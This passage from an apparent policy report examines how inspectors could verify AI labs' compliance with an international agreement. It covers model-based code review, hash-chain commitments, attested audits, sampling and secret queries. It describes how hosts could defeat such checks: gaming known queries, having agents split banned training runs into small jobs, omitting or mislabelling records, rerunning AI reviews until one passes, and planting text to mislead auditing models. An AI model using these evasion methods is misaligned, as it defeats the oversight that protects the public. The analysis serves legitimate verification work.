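The United States and China could each supply a model. Liu and colleagues tried GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 together, with one reading the papers and the other the code, and the system worked about as well as with a single model. In an inspection, each model would probably read everything, and the two sides would have to decide what to do when the models disagreed. In tests, the full system found 80% of mismatches with GPT-5.4 and 75% with DeepSeek. If the two models' misses were independent, at least one model would catch 95% of violations,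 but both would catch only 60%.

If the inspector and the host each supply a model, the inspector would want a flag from either one to count, because requiring both would let the host's model block any finding. The host would want to require both, to avoid false accusations. Counting a flag from either model would protect the inspector from a dishonest host model, but perhaps not from text planted in the code or logs to mislead both models. Allen and colleagues note that different AI models tend to fail in similar ways, and that prompts designed to defeat one model's safeguards often work on others.

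## Checking that the records are genuine and complete

A correct program can return a false answer with a valid signature if the records it reads have been doctored. For example, if the host deletes an agent's 20,000 GPU-hour training job from the table before the query runs, the program returns "no", and the hardware certifies that the agreed program produced that answer. The inspector therefore needs evidence that nobody has changed the records since the lab made them, and that they include all the work the agreement covers. Cryptography can supply most of the evidence about later changes, but evidence of completeness has to come from a source the host does not control.

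### Fixing the records early

A host commits to a file by handing over the file's fingerprint. For a log that grows every day, the host can keep a running fingerprint, called a hash chain, as Rowstron's prototype does for its conversations. In a toy version, the host multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the day's entry and keeps the last four digits. Suppose a lab logs the GPU-hours of each day's largest job, and the chain starts at 1.

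| Day | Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 400 | 7 × 1 + 400 = 407 | 0407 |
| Tuesday | 12,000 | 7 × 407 + 12,000 = 14,849 | 4849 |
| Wednesday | 900 | 7 × 4,849 + 900 = 34,843 | 4843 |

On Wednesday evening, the host gives the inspector that day's fingerprint, 4843. On Thursday, the host learns that a query about jobs above 10,000 GPU-hours is coming and changes Tuesday's entry to 9,000. Wednesday's fingerprint, recomputed from the edited log, is now 3843, which doesn't match the one the inspector holds. If the host deletes Tuesday's entry instead, the fingerprint is 3749, which doesn't match either. The inspector needs only the latest fingerprint to detect a change anywhere in the log.

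The host could easily cheat the toy rule by also raising Wednesday's entry to 1,900, which would make the final fingerprint 4843 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a compensating change. In *Mechanisms to Ensure AI Arms Control Compliance*, Mittelsteadt (2021) considers a break in the best hash functions extremely unlikely but advises governments to prepare a fallback, because some officially backed functions have turned out to be flawed.

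A fingerprint can also reveal the contents of a very short record. If a host fingerprinted only the number of GPUs in a job, the inspector could compute the fingerprint of every number up to 100,000 in under a second and see which one matched. The host can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to each record before fingerprinting it.

The host can still edit an entry before committing to it, and if it commits daily, it has up to a day to do so. Hardware that takes fingerprints while a job runs, or devices that take them from traffic on the data centre's network cables, would leave the host almost no time to make edits.

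### What the host never recorded

If an agent trains a model on chips whose logging software someone has switched off, the table has no row for the job, but the chain of fingerprints is still intact. A researcher could also label a training job as "evaluation" when it starts. The host would then commit to the false label, and every later check would confirm only that the label hadn't changed.

Mittelsteadt proposed that inspectors read part of a military system's code and then store its hash, so that they could tell at the next visit whether anyone had altered it. In a sealed inspection, by contrast, nobody outside the lab has seen the records when the host commits to them, so a matching hash is no evidence that the records were true in the first place.

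In Rowstron's prototype, the host makes the list of files, and the auditor does not compare that list with the lab's disks. A host could move a banned project to another server before making the list, and the audit would finish without an error. The auditor might notice that a listed file was missing from its search results, but not that a file had never been listed.

An omission may leave traces in the remaining files, such as a script that calls a missing module or a note about an experiment whose results are missing, but omitting a self-contained project might leave none. Inspectors have a stronger check for code. They can ask the host to show that the files it submitted for audit produce the program that is running, because a program will not compile if an essential source file is missing.

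### Linking an audit to the running program

Imamura, who works for the Japanese company Acompany, designed attestable audit for software whose developer will not show it to customers. The design assumes that the developer may present forged or outdated certificates, or combine certificates from different programs. It works as follows:

1. The developer compiles the source code inside protected hardware, which makes this an attestable build. The hardware signs a build certificate containing fingerprints of the source code, the build settings and the finished program.
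2. The developer runs an audit of the same source code inside protected hardware. The hardware signs an audit certificate containing fingerprints of the source code and build settings, along with the audit's settings and verdicts in readable form.
3. The developer installs the program and sends both certificates to the inspector.
4. The machine running the program sends the inspector a signed fingerprint of it.
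5. The inspector checks all the signatures and confirms that the published build and audit tools produced the certificates.
6. The inspector compares the fingerprints.

With invented fingerprints, shortened to four characters, a successful match would look like this:

| | Source code | Build settings | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit certificate | a41f | 77c0 | |
| Build certificate | a41f | 77c0 | e93b |
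| Running program | | | e93b |

The verdicts apply to source code a41f, which produced program e93b, the program now running. The inspector can establish this without seeing the source code or the program. If the developer had audited a cleaned-up copy of the source code, the fingerprint in the audit certificate would not match.

The build and audit tools have to be public so that the inspector can compute their fingerprints independently. Otherwise the inspector would have to trust whoever supplied them.

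How much a verdict shows depends on the audit method. Checking a formal proof establishes that a stated property holds under stated assumptions, while fuzzing shows only that the program did not fail during that test.

The match makes it hard for a host to leave out source code the running program needs. A host could still change a library that the program loads after it starts, because this would not alter the program's own fingerprint. Imamura therefore wants the machine's attestation to cover such libraries separately. The method also applies only to programs the inspector asks about, so it would miss code for an experiment that ended last month.

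A developer can also have a model's weights audited. The audit certificate might contain the model's score on a safety test, and a server running published code would report the fingerprint of the weights it had loaded. An inspector could use the certificate and the fingerprint to confirm that the model a lab offers to customers is the one evaluators tested.

#### The prototype

Imamura's prototype checks the syntax of a Python program and scans it with Bandit, a free tool that looks for security flaws. Both steps run inside an Intel enclave on a machine rented from Microsoft. The processor then signs a report tied to the program's fingerprint and the scan results.

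The prototype shows that an existing scanner can run inside protected hardware and produce a signed audit certificate. It does not include the build or the matching, and it does not use a language model. It provides no evidence about how well the full procedure would work on an AI lab's code.

#### Showing only the favourable audits

Imamura warns that a developer can run many audits and present only the favourable ones. A certificate shows that one audit produced certain results, not that "no audit ever failed". The proposed remedy is for inspectors to specify the audit settings instead of accepting whatever the developer sends.

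This works for a fixed test, which gives the same verdict every time. A language model may give different answers on different runs, as it did in Rowstron's experiment. Suppose some prohibited code has a 20% chance of passing an AI review, and the host runs the review ten times with the prescribed settings. If the runs are independent, its chance of getting at least one pass is:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

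Imamura's certificates would not show failed attempts, because the design lets developers produce certificates on their own and reuse them. For AI reviews, an inspector should accept only runs the inspector started, or require the audit hardware to record every attempt in a log the host cannot edit.

As with any enclave, someone who extracted the hardware's signing key could forge the certificates. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted such keys with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud company, host the hardware. The United States and China would struggle to find a large cloud company that both considered neutral.

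### The missing half of Facebook's American users

Records can be badly incomplete even if nobody intends to deceive. In 2018 Facebook announced that it would share data with academics studying misinformation, which it did through a research consortium called Social Science One. The data covered every link shared publicly on Facebook at least 100 times since January 2017. It included the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions for each link, broken down by age, country, politics and other traits.

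On 10 September 2021, Facebook announced that the American figures in data it had given to misinformation researchers left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect, about half of its users in the United States. Researchers had already used the data in numerous studies over two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

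Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the data with a public Facebook report on widely viewed content, which it did not match, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). A commitment would not have exposed the error, because Facebook could have fingerprinted the incomplete data on the first day and every later copy would have matched. Checking individual figures against the activity of the users who were included would not have exposed it either.

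*Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, published a few weeks before Facebook's announcement, had already found a sign of the error. It compared Facebook's data with figures from Nielsen, a company that measures audiences. Among links that appeared in both, fake news made up 7% of clicks in Nielsen's figures but 10% in Facebook's. The gap could have had an innocent cause, such as a difference between people using phones and people using computers. But in a 2022 addendum, Allen, Mobius and colleagues report that when Facebook supplied corrected data, its figure fell to 7%.

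An inspector who compared a lab's job logs with its electricity use would face the same difficulty, since a small mismatch can have many causes. The agreement should state how large a mismatch the host has to explain. Otherwise, inspectors might dismiss a real omission as noise.

The Facebook error was probably an accident, because it made fake news look more common on the site than it was. The main conclusion of the study by Allen, Mobius and colleagues still held after the correction. They had found that the data overstated the share of clicks going to fake news by a factor of about four, and the correction reduced this to about three.

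The rest of the overstatement came from a rule Facebook had never hidden. The data left out links with fewer than 100 public shares, and fake news was more likely than other links to pass that threshold. Without the threshold, fake news made up only 2.5% of clicks in Nielsen's figures. A minimum size for logging could distort the answer to a query about an AI lab in the same way. If the lab had to log only jobs above 100 GPU-hours, and its agents mostly ran smaller ones, an accurate log would greatly understate how much research the agents did.

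### Declaring before anyone knows whether inspectors will come

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has long dealt with operators who might leave things out of their records. Its 2017 guide to fuel fabrication plants lists ways a plant could hide a diversion and ways inspectors can respond. If a plant fails to record a delivery of uranium, for example, the IAEA can compare the plant's records with the sender's. A plant might also borrow material from another site to fill a gap before an inspection, so inspectors visit sites simultaneously or at random. A lab could similarly move incriminating jobs between data centres, so inspectors would want commitments from every data centre covering the same hours.

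Another IAEA method deals with operators who would report truthfully only when they expected an inspection. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "mailbox declaration" as agreed information that a plant operator sends to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time. A fuel plant might report its deliveries, material in process, products and shipments every day. The IAEA typically combines these declarations with short-notice random inspections.

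*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes the mailbox method. The operator enters the day's declaration in a tamper-resistant computer, the "mailbox", and keeps the declared material on site for an agreed period. Inspectors arrive on a random day, open the mailbox and compare that day's declaration with what they find, so the operator has to decide whether to lie before knowing whether anyone will check.

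A shorter holding period is more convenient for the plant but requires more inspections. For one model plant, Boyer and colleagues calculated that six inspections a year would require the operator to hold material for 32 days, while 18 would reduce this to 11 days. They thought 10 to 14 inspections would suit both sides. The aim was a 50% chance of detecting, within a year, the diversion of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium.

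They also worked out how to catch a plant that enriched undeclared uranium. In their example, the operator has understated the plant's capacity by 20%, and needs about 19 days to produce the 75 kilograms. It avoids the 14 days of the annual stocktaking, when it knows inspectors will be there, which leaves 351 days on which it might cheat. If inspectors make 13 random visits on those days, the chance that at least one coincides with the cheating is:

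1 − (1 − 19/351)^13 ≈ 51%

An operator who cheats more slowly, to be less conspicuous, has undeclared cylinders connected for longer and is more likely to meet an inspector.

By 2006, fuel plants and similar sites had used mailbox declarations for about two decades, but using them to detect undeclared enrichment was still a proposal. According to the IAEA's 2017 guide, short-notice random inspections had become typical for checking deliveries at plants that make fuel from low-enriched uranium.

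An AI lab could submit fingerprints of its logs every hour, and inspectors could then choose random hours to examine. But a computation is over once the job ends, unlike a cylinder of uranium, which an inspector can weigh while it is still on site. The lab would therefore have to keep the code, data and saved models needed to repeat part of a job. Storing these costs money, so the two sides would have to negotiate how long to keep them, much as nuclear operators do with cylinders.

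A lab could also react to news of an inspection much faster than a uranium plant could. Boyer and colleagues proposed cameras to catch a plant operator disconnecting undeclared cylinders after an inspection is announced but before the inspectors arrive. A lab can stop a job in seconds, so even a minute's notice could be too long unless a device outside the host's control had already recorded what the chips were doing.

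### How many records to check

A sealed program can read every row of a job table, but checking whether a row is true takes more effort. It may mean repeating part of the job or having a language model read the code and transcripts behind it. Inspectors would do this for a random sample. If a proportion p of the records are violations, and each check recognises a violation when it meets one, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

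1 − (1 − p)^n

For a violation rate of 1% and 300 checks, this gives:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If 300 random checks find no violations, the inspector can rule out a violation rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of a large collection, so 300 checks are about as informative for ten million records as for 100,000.

Even a low rate of violations can amount to many jobs. Meta's two research clusters would run roughly 1,044,000 jobs in a quarter, and 1% of those is 10,440. If only one job in the quarter broke the rules, 300 checks would have about a 0.03% chance of finding it.

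Inspectors are more likely to select large jobs if they sample random GPU-hours instead of random jobs. At the rate Meta's clusters were used, three months would contain about 41 million GPU-hours. A sample of 300 would then have about a 7% chance of including a forbidden job of 10,000 GPU-hours, and raising that chance to 95% would take more than 12,000 checks. If a rule applies only to large jobs, checking all of them would be simpler, since there would be at most about 4,100 of that size or larger.

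Inspectors also need a larger sample when checks miss some violations. Baumgärtner and Gurevych's best models found about 47% of mismatches. If an AI reviewer detected violations at that rate and its misses were independent, inspectors would need about 640 clean checks to rule out a 1% violation rate with the same confidence.

The host should commit to the records before the inspector draws the sample, because a host that knew which records would come up could correct them and leave the rest. The inspector also has to draw the sample from everything the agreement covers. If the host has left out a share h of its jobs, 300 clean checks limit violations only among the rest. The true rate across all jobs could be as high as:

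h + (1 − h) × 1%

If a lab left half of its jobs out of the log, as Facebook left out half of its American users, up to 50.5% of all its jobs could be violations even if every check found no violation. More checks would not help, because the missing jobs could not be sampled. Before relying on a sample, inspectors should compare the log's total GPU-hours with an independent measurement of how long the chips were running.

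## Secret and disclosed queries, and how hosts prepare for known checks

Genuine and complete records can still mislead an inspector if the host knew the queries in advance. Suppose a lab knows that a query returns only agent-launched training jobs above 10,000 GPU-hours. The lab can have its agents run jobs of 9,000 GPU-hours and log every one truthfully. Because nothing was forged, the records will match their commitments, and the lab will pass the check every quarter.

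A secret query would be harder to prepare for, but the host would have to let an unknown program read its most valuable files. A check for a certain training method might expose a breach, or it might reveal to a rival which method the lab uses. Harack and colleagues note that a suite of such checks could reveal quite a bit about a lab's code. They assume that the host can read each check and refuse it. But a host that has read a check knows how to pass it, and Harack and colleagues could not say how the resulting negotiation would turn out.

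### Volkswagen and the published emissions test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product designed to pass a known test. American regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that about 482,000 Volkswagen diesels contained software that detected tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and the engine's running time. The pollution controls worked fully only during tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

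Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads, a test Volkswagen had not prepared for. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the deception only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

A week after its announcement, the EPA told carmakers it would add tests under other conditions drivers might normally encounter. It did not say what these tests would be, and an official said carmakers did not need to know. The pollution limits remained public, so companies still knew what standard their cars had to meet.

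An AI agreement could also combine a public rule with a secret check, but this was easier for the EPA for two reasons. Anyone can rent a car and drive it without telling the manufacturer, whereas a lab controls access to its records. An unannounced exhaust test also reveals little that a carmaker needs to hide.

Hosts can also learn what to prepare for by watching inspectors work. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a search tool that helps regulators find fraudulent advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to find scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that appeared. This made the problem look smaller without the expense of checking all advertisements.

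A sealed query could reveal its subject in a similar way. In Rowstron's prototype, the auditor requests files from the host one at a time, so the host could guess what a secret query is about from the files it has to supply. A secret query would be safer if it read every record, including those it did not need.

### The secret formula for choosing tax audits

The IRS gives tax returns a computer score that estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax owed, and staff consider high-scoring returns for examination. The agency developed the scoring formula from detailed audits of randomly chosen returns and keeps it secret. A 1981 amendment exempts the IRS's standards for selecting returns from any legal disclosure requirement if the Treasury determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" tax enforcement. The worry is that taxpayers who knew the formula could adjust false returns to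 keep their scores low.

The same reasoning applies to a lab that knows which patterns in its job logs would prompt a closer look. But the tax formula only helps decide whom to examine. A high score does not establish that anyone owes money, so an examiner still has to ask for evidence, and the taxpayer can see those questions and challenge the result in court.

Inspectors could use secret queries in this limited role too. A "yes" would entitle the inspector to run a second query that the host had read, but would not itself count as a breach. This would protect an honest lab from a verdict it could not understand. It would do less to protect the lab's secrets, because the first query would already have read the files. Taxpayers face less of this risk because the IRS does not compete with them.

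### Harack's case for privacy on both sides

Harack argues that a verification system should protect the inspector's tests as well as the host's data, because a host could prepare for a known test. In their joint report, Harack and colleagues recommend developing the hardware and general software in the open as far as possible, perhaps with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. They think at least some of the test content should stay private, and that major states should have tests they never show to anyone else.

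Someone still has to make sure that a secret test is not a tool for espionage. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a military AI model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. The answer could expose a weakness in the host's defences. They do not claim to have a robust solution, but they suggest several partial ones:

- Experts from neutral states could read the test.
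- Publicly available software could scan it for signs of spying.
- The two sides could swap random parts of it for open-source equivalents. If the results changed sharply, the test was probably doing something its author had not declared.

An inspector could design a test to get past a public scanner, just as a host can design records to pass a public query. Keeping the scanner secret wouldn't solve this, because someone would then have to check the scanner. Using neutral experts avoids this regress, but they would learn secrets from both sides.

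### Research on audits under manipulation

Computer scientists have studied a version of this dilemma mathematically. Most of their work concerns audits that check whether a company's software treats two groups of people equally. A common measure, demographic parity, compares the share of each group that receives a favourable decision. If a bank's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points.

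#### Switching models after the audit

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a company that answers an auditor honestly and then switches to a different model. The new model must answer the auditor's old questions the same way, because the auditor might repeat them, but it can answer other questions differently. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate whichever such model the company adopts.

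An ordinary random sample may not meet this standard. Suppose a group has 200 members and the auditor queries the model about 100 of them, chosen at random. This gives a good estimate of the group's approval rate. But if the model is flexible enough, the company can then change its decisions about the other 100 and move the rate by up to 50 percentage points.

An auditor who knows what kind of model the company uses can ask fewer questions. Suppose a bank approves everyone above a certain income, and there are 1,000 possible cut-offs. The auditor can ask about an income in the middle, then halve the remaining range with each new question. Ten questions are enough to find the cut-off, and the bank then cannot change any decision without contradicting an earlier answer.

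Yan and Zhang identified the best fixed strategy for choosing questions, but computing it is impractical. They also designed a randomised method that needs only somewhat more questions and is practical if the auditor can efficiently train models of the same kind as the company's.

Large modern models mostly remove this advantage. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a model can fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing questions beats random sampling, because one answer reveals nothing about the others. If an auditor checked 10% of each group, for example, the company could afterwards still set the gap between the groups anywhere within a range of 180 percentage points, out of a maximum of 200 (from 100 points in favour of one group to 100 in favour of the other). In experiments with four types of model,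 the more flexible ones were harder to audit.

Larger audits do help. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a company with a completely flexible model can always widen the gap after passing:

increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) / s

Here B is the number of decisions the auditor checks, N is the number the company could reverse to widen the gap, and s is the size of the larger group. Suppose there are two groups of 500, and the model approves half of each. The company could reject the 250 approved members of one group and approve the 250 rejected members of the other, so N is 500. If the auditor checks 100 decisions, the company can still create a gap of at least 80 percentage points. Checking 400 reduces this to 20 points, provided the auditor picks only decisions the company would want to reverse.

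A lab's past records are easier to protect than a company's model, because a commitment fixes all of them, even those nobody checks. The research applies more directly to the lab's future work. A clean answer about last quarter does not restrict what the lab's agents do this quarter, so the inspector has to keep asking.

#### Keeping the inspector's own evidence private

A company can also give false answers during the audit itself. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies auditors who compare a company's answers with independent data, such as social media posts that a moderation system clearly ought to allow. It proves that a company can always give answers that seem both fair and honest if it knows all of this data. The proof assumes that a fair model could plausibly match the data, since otherwise there would be no need for an audit.

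This suggests that inspectors at an AI lab could gain a lot by keeping their own evidence secret, even if every query were public. That evidence might be an estimate of a data centre's electricity use or a former employee's account of one project. A host that did not know which jobs the inspectors could confirm independently would risk being caught with every false entry. Inspectors can keep this evidence away from the host's files, so unlike a secret query, it creates no new opportunity for espionage.

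### Public questions with secret details

The two sides could agree on the general form of a query and let the inspector choose some of its details in secret. For example, a query meant to catch agents that split a large training run into smaller jobs could add up the GPU-hours of all jobs that continue from the same saved model within a certain number of days. It would then report whether the total exceeds 10,000 GPU-hours. The program and the limit would be public, but the inspector would secretly choose the number of days, between 7 and 90.

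To be sure of passing, a cheating lab would have to spread the pieces over more than 90 days, which would slow its research. If the inspector used 90 days every time, the query would more often combine unrelated projects and raise false alarms. Varying the period reduces false alarms, and the lab must still prepare for the longest one. The host can also try all 84 permitted periods on its own records beforehand, so it knows the worst that the query could reveal.

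The secret details should affect only how the inspector looks for a breach, not what counts as one. Otherwise a lab could break the agreement with no way of knowing it. The agreement also has to limit how often the inspector can vary the details, so that repeated answers do not reveal an exact figure.

### Random draws from an agreed library

Another compromise is to let the host read every possible check but not know which ones the inspector will use. Suppose the two sides agree on a library of 200 checks, and a given violation would show up in five of them. After the host has committed its records, the inspector draws 40 checks at random. The chance of missing all five is:

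160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197 × 156/196 ≈ 32%

The inspector therefore has about a 68% chance of catching the violation. If the lab repeated it every quarter and the inspector made a fresh draw each time, the chance of catching it within a year would be about 99%. To reach 95% in a single quarter, the inspector would need to draw 90 checks.

Running all 200 checks would catch this violation every time, and the checks that are short scripts would need little computing. But checks that use a language model take longer, each check can produce a false alarm, and each answer gives the inspector some information about the lab. With a random draw, the inspector receives only 40 answers, but the host still has to prepare for all 200 checks.

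A host that has read the library can work out which five checks could expose its violation. If it hides the violation from four of them, the chance of detection falls to 20%. If it hides the violation from all five, drawing more checks will not detect it. The library should therefore include checks for the same violation in different kinds of evidence, such as job logs, code and agents' transcripts, so that one disguise does not defeat several checks. The two sides would also need to add new checks regularly.

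Neither side has to trust the other to make the draw. Each can commit to a secret number from 1 to 200 and then reveal it. If the numbers are 137 and 91, their sum is 228, and subtracting 200 gives check 28. The result is random as long as one side chose its number at random. They repeat this, ignoring duplicates, until they have 40 checks.

#### Hiding the draw from the host

The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues proposes a way to keep the host from learning which questions the auditor chose. The host answers every question in a large agreed set and commits to its answers. The auditor then collects a random selection through private information retrieval, an encryption technique for looking up a database entry without revealing which one. Looking up an answer in a one-gigabyte database took about 0.12 seconds.

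A company that knows which people the auditor will ask about can cheat with few false answers. If the auditor asks about 400 people, 200 in each of two groups, changing two answers hides one percentage point of unfairness. When the selection is secret, the company has to change answers throughout the larger set the auditor chose from. This gives the auditor more chances to catch false answers with "canaries", questions whose true answers the auditor already knows.

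Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect using several public datasets, assuming that the company wanted to hide half of its unfairness. With 50 canaries and data on criminal defendants, hiding the selection raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90%. With data on hate speech, where one group was very small, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

These figures may overstate the benefit. They assume that the company removes the whole gap between the groups to be confident of passing, although it needs to hide only half. The theorem behind them gives a sufficient number of changes, which may not be the minimum. A company willing to accept a higher risk of failing could change fewer answers and would be less likely to alter a canary.

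Protected hardware could run all 200 checks in the library, and the inspector could privately collect 40 of the answers. The host would not find out which 40, so it could not concentrate on disguising its work from those checks. But it also could not tell what the inspector had learned, and would have to assume that the inspector might have any of the 200 answers.

### Revealing the query later

An inspector could also keep a query secret while it runs and reveal it months later. The inspector would commit to the query at the start so that it could not later substitute a harmless one. The host could then see whether the test had been fair and expose an inspector who had used it to spy.

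Harack and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, called cryptographic escrow, for the host's own declarations. A state commits to sensitive information, such as the locations of its facilities, and reveals it in stages. The delay can be long at first and shorten as the agreement proves reliable. They warn that the hidden information could be false and that this might go unnoticed until much later, so they suggest revealing parts of it early, ideally chosen at random or by the other side.

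The host could apply this idea to queries by opening some of them before they run. Suppose the inspector submits 20 sealed queries and the host picks 10 at random to read. If one of the 20 was designed for spying, the host has a 50% chance of finding it before it accesses any records. The inspector would have to write twice as many queries as it needed, because the 10 the host read would no longer be secret.

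Delayed disclosure has two drawbacks that better scheduling cannot remove. A host that discovers espionage six months later cannot get its secret back. And once the inspector reveals an honest query, the host can prepare for it, so inspectors would need a steady supply of new ones. A longer delay keeps each query useful for longer, but the host also waits longer to find out whether someone has spied on it.

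### Examining old records with newer software

A host can rehearse against today's software, but it is much harder to prepare for programs that nobody has written yet. If a lab has to keep its committed records, the two sides can develop better checks in later years and run them on the old data. Suppose each year's new software has a 30% chance of exposing a well-disguised violation, and the chances are independent. After five years, the chance that at least one version has exposed it is:

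1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

This would be especially useful for reviews by language models. Newer models have already done better than older ones in the tests on research code, so a later model may detect a disguise that a current one misses.

Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require algorithms to undergo any tests that inspectors later develop. A lab considering cheating would have to expect that it would eventually either fail a test or refuse a reasonable one. Other states might treat the refusal itself as a breach.

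Labs would have good reasons to resist an unlimited requirement. The archive would be expensive to store, and it would hold years of secrets in a form that a thief could use. New software would also have to apply the rules in force when the lab did the work. For inspectors, the main weakness is delay. A discovery five years later may come long after the lab has benefited from the banned research, so re-examination is better for deterring violations than for giving timely warning of them.

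### When the risk of exposure deters cheating

A determined host might get past any of these arrangements. The case for using them anyway rests on an idea that the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell developed in "Security Against Covert Adversaries" (2007). A covert adversary is willing to cheat but wants to avoid exposure. A check can deter such an adversary without being perfect, as long as:

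chance of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating

With a 68% chance of detection, a host's loss from exposure has to be about one and a half times its gain to deter cheating. If the host cheats repeatedly over four quarters, the chance of catching it at least once rises to 99%, so the loss needs to be only slightly larger than the gain.

The calculation depends on how likely the host thinks it is to be caught. Volkswagen's deception eventually cost the company more than €30 billion, yet it went on for years, presumably because the people responsible did not expect regulators to look beyond the laboratory test. A host with a copy of the library could test its violation against all 200 checks. If the violation passed, the host would know that the library could not expose it, and a larger penalty would make no difference. Secret details, private evidence and future software all help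 because they prevent the host from being sure it will escape detection.

Deterrence also fails when the gain is large enough. According to Harack, superintelligence could give the state controlling it a decisive and permanent military advantage. A government that believed this might accept any penalty, especially if it expected to gain the advantage before other countries could respond.

Detection also has to convince other governments. If a host can blame a logging fault and be believed half the time, the 68% chance of detection becomes a 34% chance of consequences, and the penalty has to be about three times the gain to deter cheating. Clear rules for telling a fault from a deception would therefore strengthen deterrence without adding checks.

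The people who decide to cheat may also not be the ones who face the consequences. A research team under pressure to beat a competitor could break a rule that its own government wanted it to follow. The government would suffer much of the diplomatic damage, while the team might think mainly about its next model. Penalties between states would have little effect on that team unless the government also punished violations at home.

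The same reasoning applies to an inspector who is tempted to spy. Disclosing some queries early and the rest later makes espionage risky, and a country caught spying could lose its right to inspect. But that country might value one important training method more than several more years of inspections.

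## What the answers reveal about proprietary research

An inspector who follows every rule still learns something from each answer. If a program can give A different answers, each one carries at most log₂(A) bits on average. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Rowstron's limit of about 80 bits per session comes from allowing 40 questions with four permitted answers each:

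40 × log₂(4) = 80 bits

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs do not reduce this figure. They provide what the United Nations handbook on private computation calls input privacy, which stops whoever runs a computation from seeing the data. Output privacy, which means that the results expose no more about the data than its owners allow, needs separate measures.

Eighty bits is tiny compared with a model's weights. At 16 bits per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model contains 208 billion bits, so copying it through the answers would take 2.6 billion sessions. An encryption key is much smaller, at 256 bits. Rowstron argues that the limit makes recovering such a key infeasible. That is true of a single session, but four sessions could carry 320 bits, more than the whole key. Three could carry 240, leaving 65,536 possible keys, which an ordinary computer could try in moments. A spy would probably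 need more sessions, because the answer to a question such as "Is the first bit of the key 1?" is normally only "true" or "false". At one bit per question, 240 bits would take six sessions.

The limit should therefore apply to the combined total across all sessions and all inspectors who might share answers. If five allied countries each have 40 questions a quarter, the host should plan as if one inspector had 200.

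Ordinary inspections would leak much less than the maximum. If an honest lab has a 95% chance of answering "no" to each yes-or-no question, the average answer carries about 0.29 bits, and 40 answers carry about 11. An inspector trying to extract secrets would instead choose questions whose answers are hard to predict. A host that sees many such questions has reason to suspect the inspector is looking for something other than breaches.

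### Finding a number by moving the threshold

An inspector who may change the 10,000 GPU-hour limit in the GPU-hour query can use it to find the size of the largest training job that an agent launched. Suppose the job used between 1 and 1,048,576 GPU-hours. Each question can halve the remaining range, so about 20 questions find the figure to the nearest hour. Finding it to within a factor of two takes at most five, because the range contains only 20 doublings. If the largest job used 90,000 GPU-hours, four questions are enough:

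| Did an agent launch a job of more than... | Answer | Remaining range (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 GPU-hours? | Yes | 1,024 to 1,048,576 |
| 32,768 GPU-hours? | Yes | 32,768 to 1,048,576 |
| 131,072 GPU-hours? | No | 32,768 to 131,072 |
| 65,536 GPU-hours? | Yes | 65,536 to 131,072 |

A rival who saw the answers would know roughly how large an experiment the lab trusts its agents to run, even though each question looks like a reasonable compliance check.

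With a fixed threshold and only "yes" or "no" as answers, the query reveals at most one bit per quarter. Repeating it on the same records reveals nothing new. If the two sides later lower the threshold to 5,000 GPU-hours, they should apply the new one only to later records, because running it on old records could help narrow down the actual GPU-hour figure. Re-examining an archive with better software can also reveal more about the same records, so those answers should count towards the limit too.

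### When one answer is worth more than a bit

The number of bits in an answer does not measure how useful the answer is. *ZKSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using lists of the open-source components in commercial software. Its system lets a customer ask whether a product contains a component with a known security flaw and receive a zero-knowledge proof of the answer, without seeing anything else on the list.

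Anyone can look up which open-source components depend on which others, so a customer who learns that a product contains one component can infer that it contains several more. Sorger and colleagues estimate that a "yes" reveals about 17 further components on average in npm, a collection of JavaScript software, and about 120 in Cargo, its equivalent for the Rust language. They estimate that a "no" rules out about one other component. These are upper estimates, because they assume the customer has unusually complete knowledge of how people use the components.

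The limit of log₂(A) bits applies to the average answer, so a single answer can reveal more. An answer with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits. If one product in 1,000 contains a certain component, a "yes" carries about ten bits, while a "no" carries almost none.

A "yes" about one training method can also reveal other parts of the set-up. If the method works only with a certain kind of data or arrangement of chips, a rival can infer that the lab uses those too. A "yes" could also help a rival that already has a short list of guesses. If it is considering ten methods but has enough chips to test only two, it would know which one to test first.

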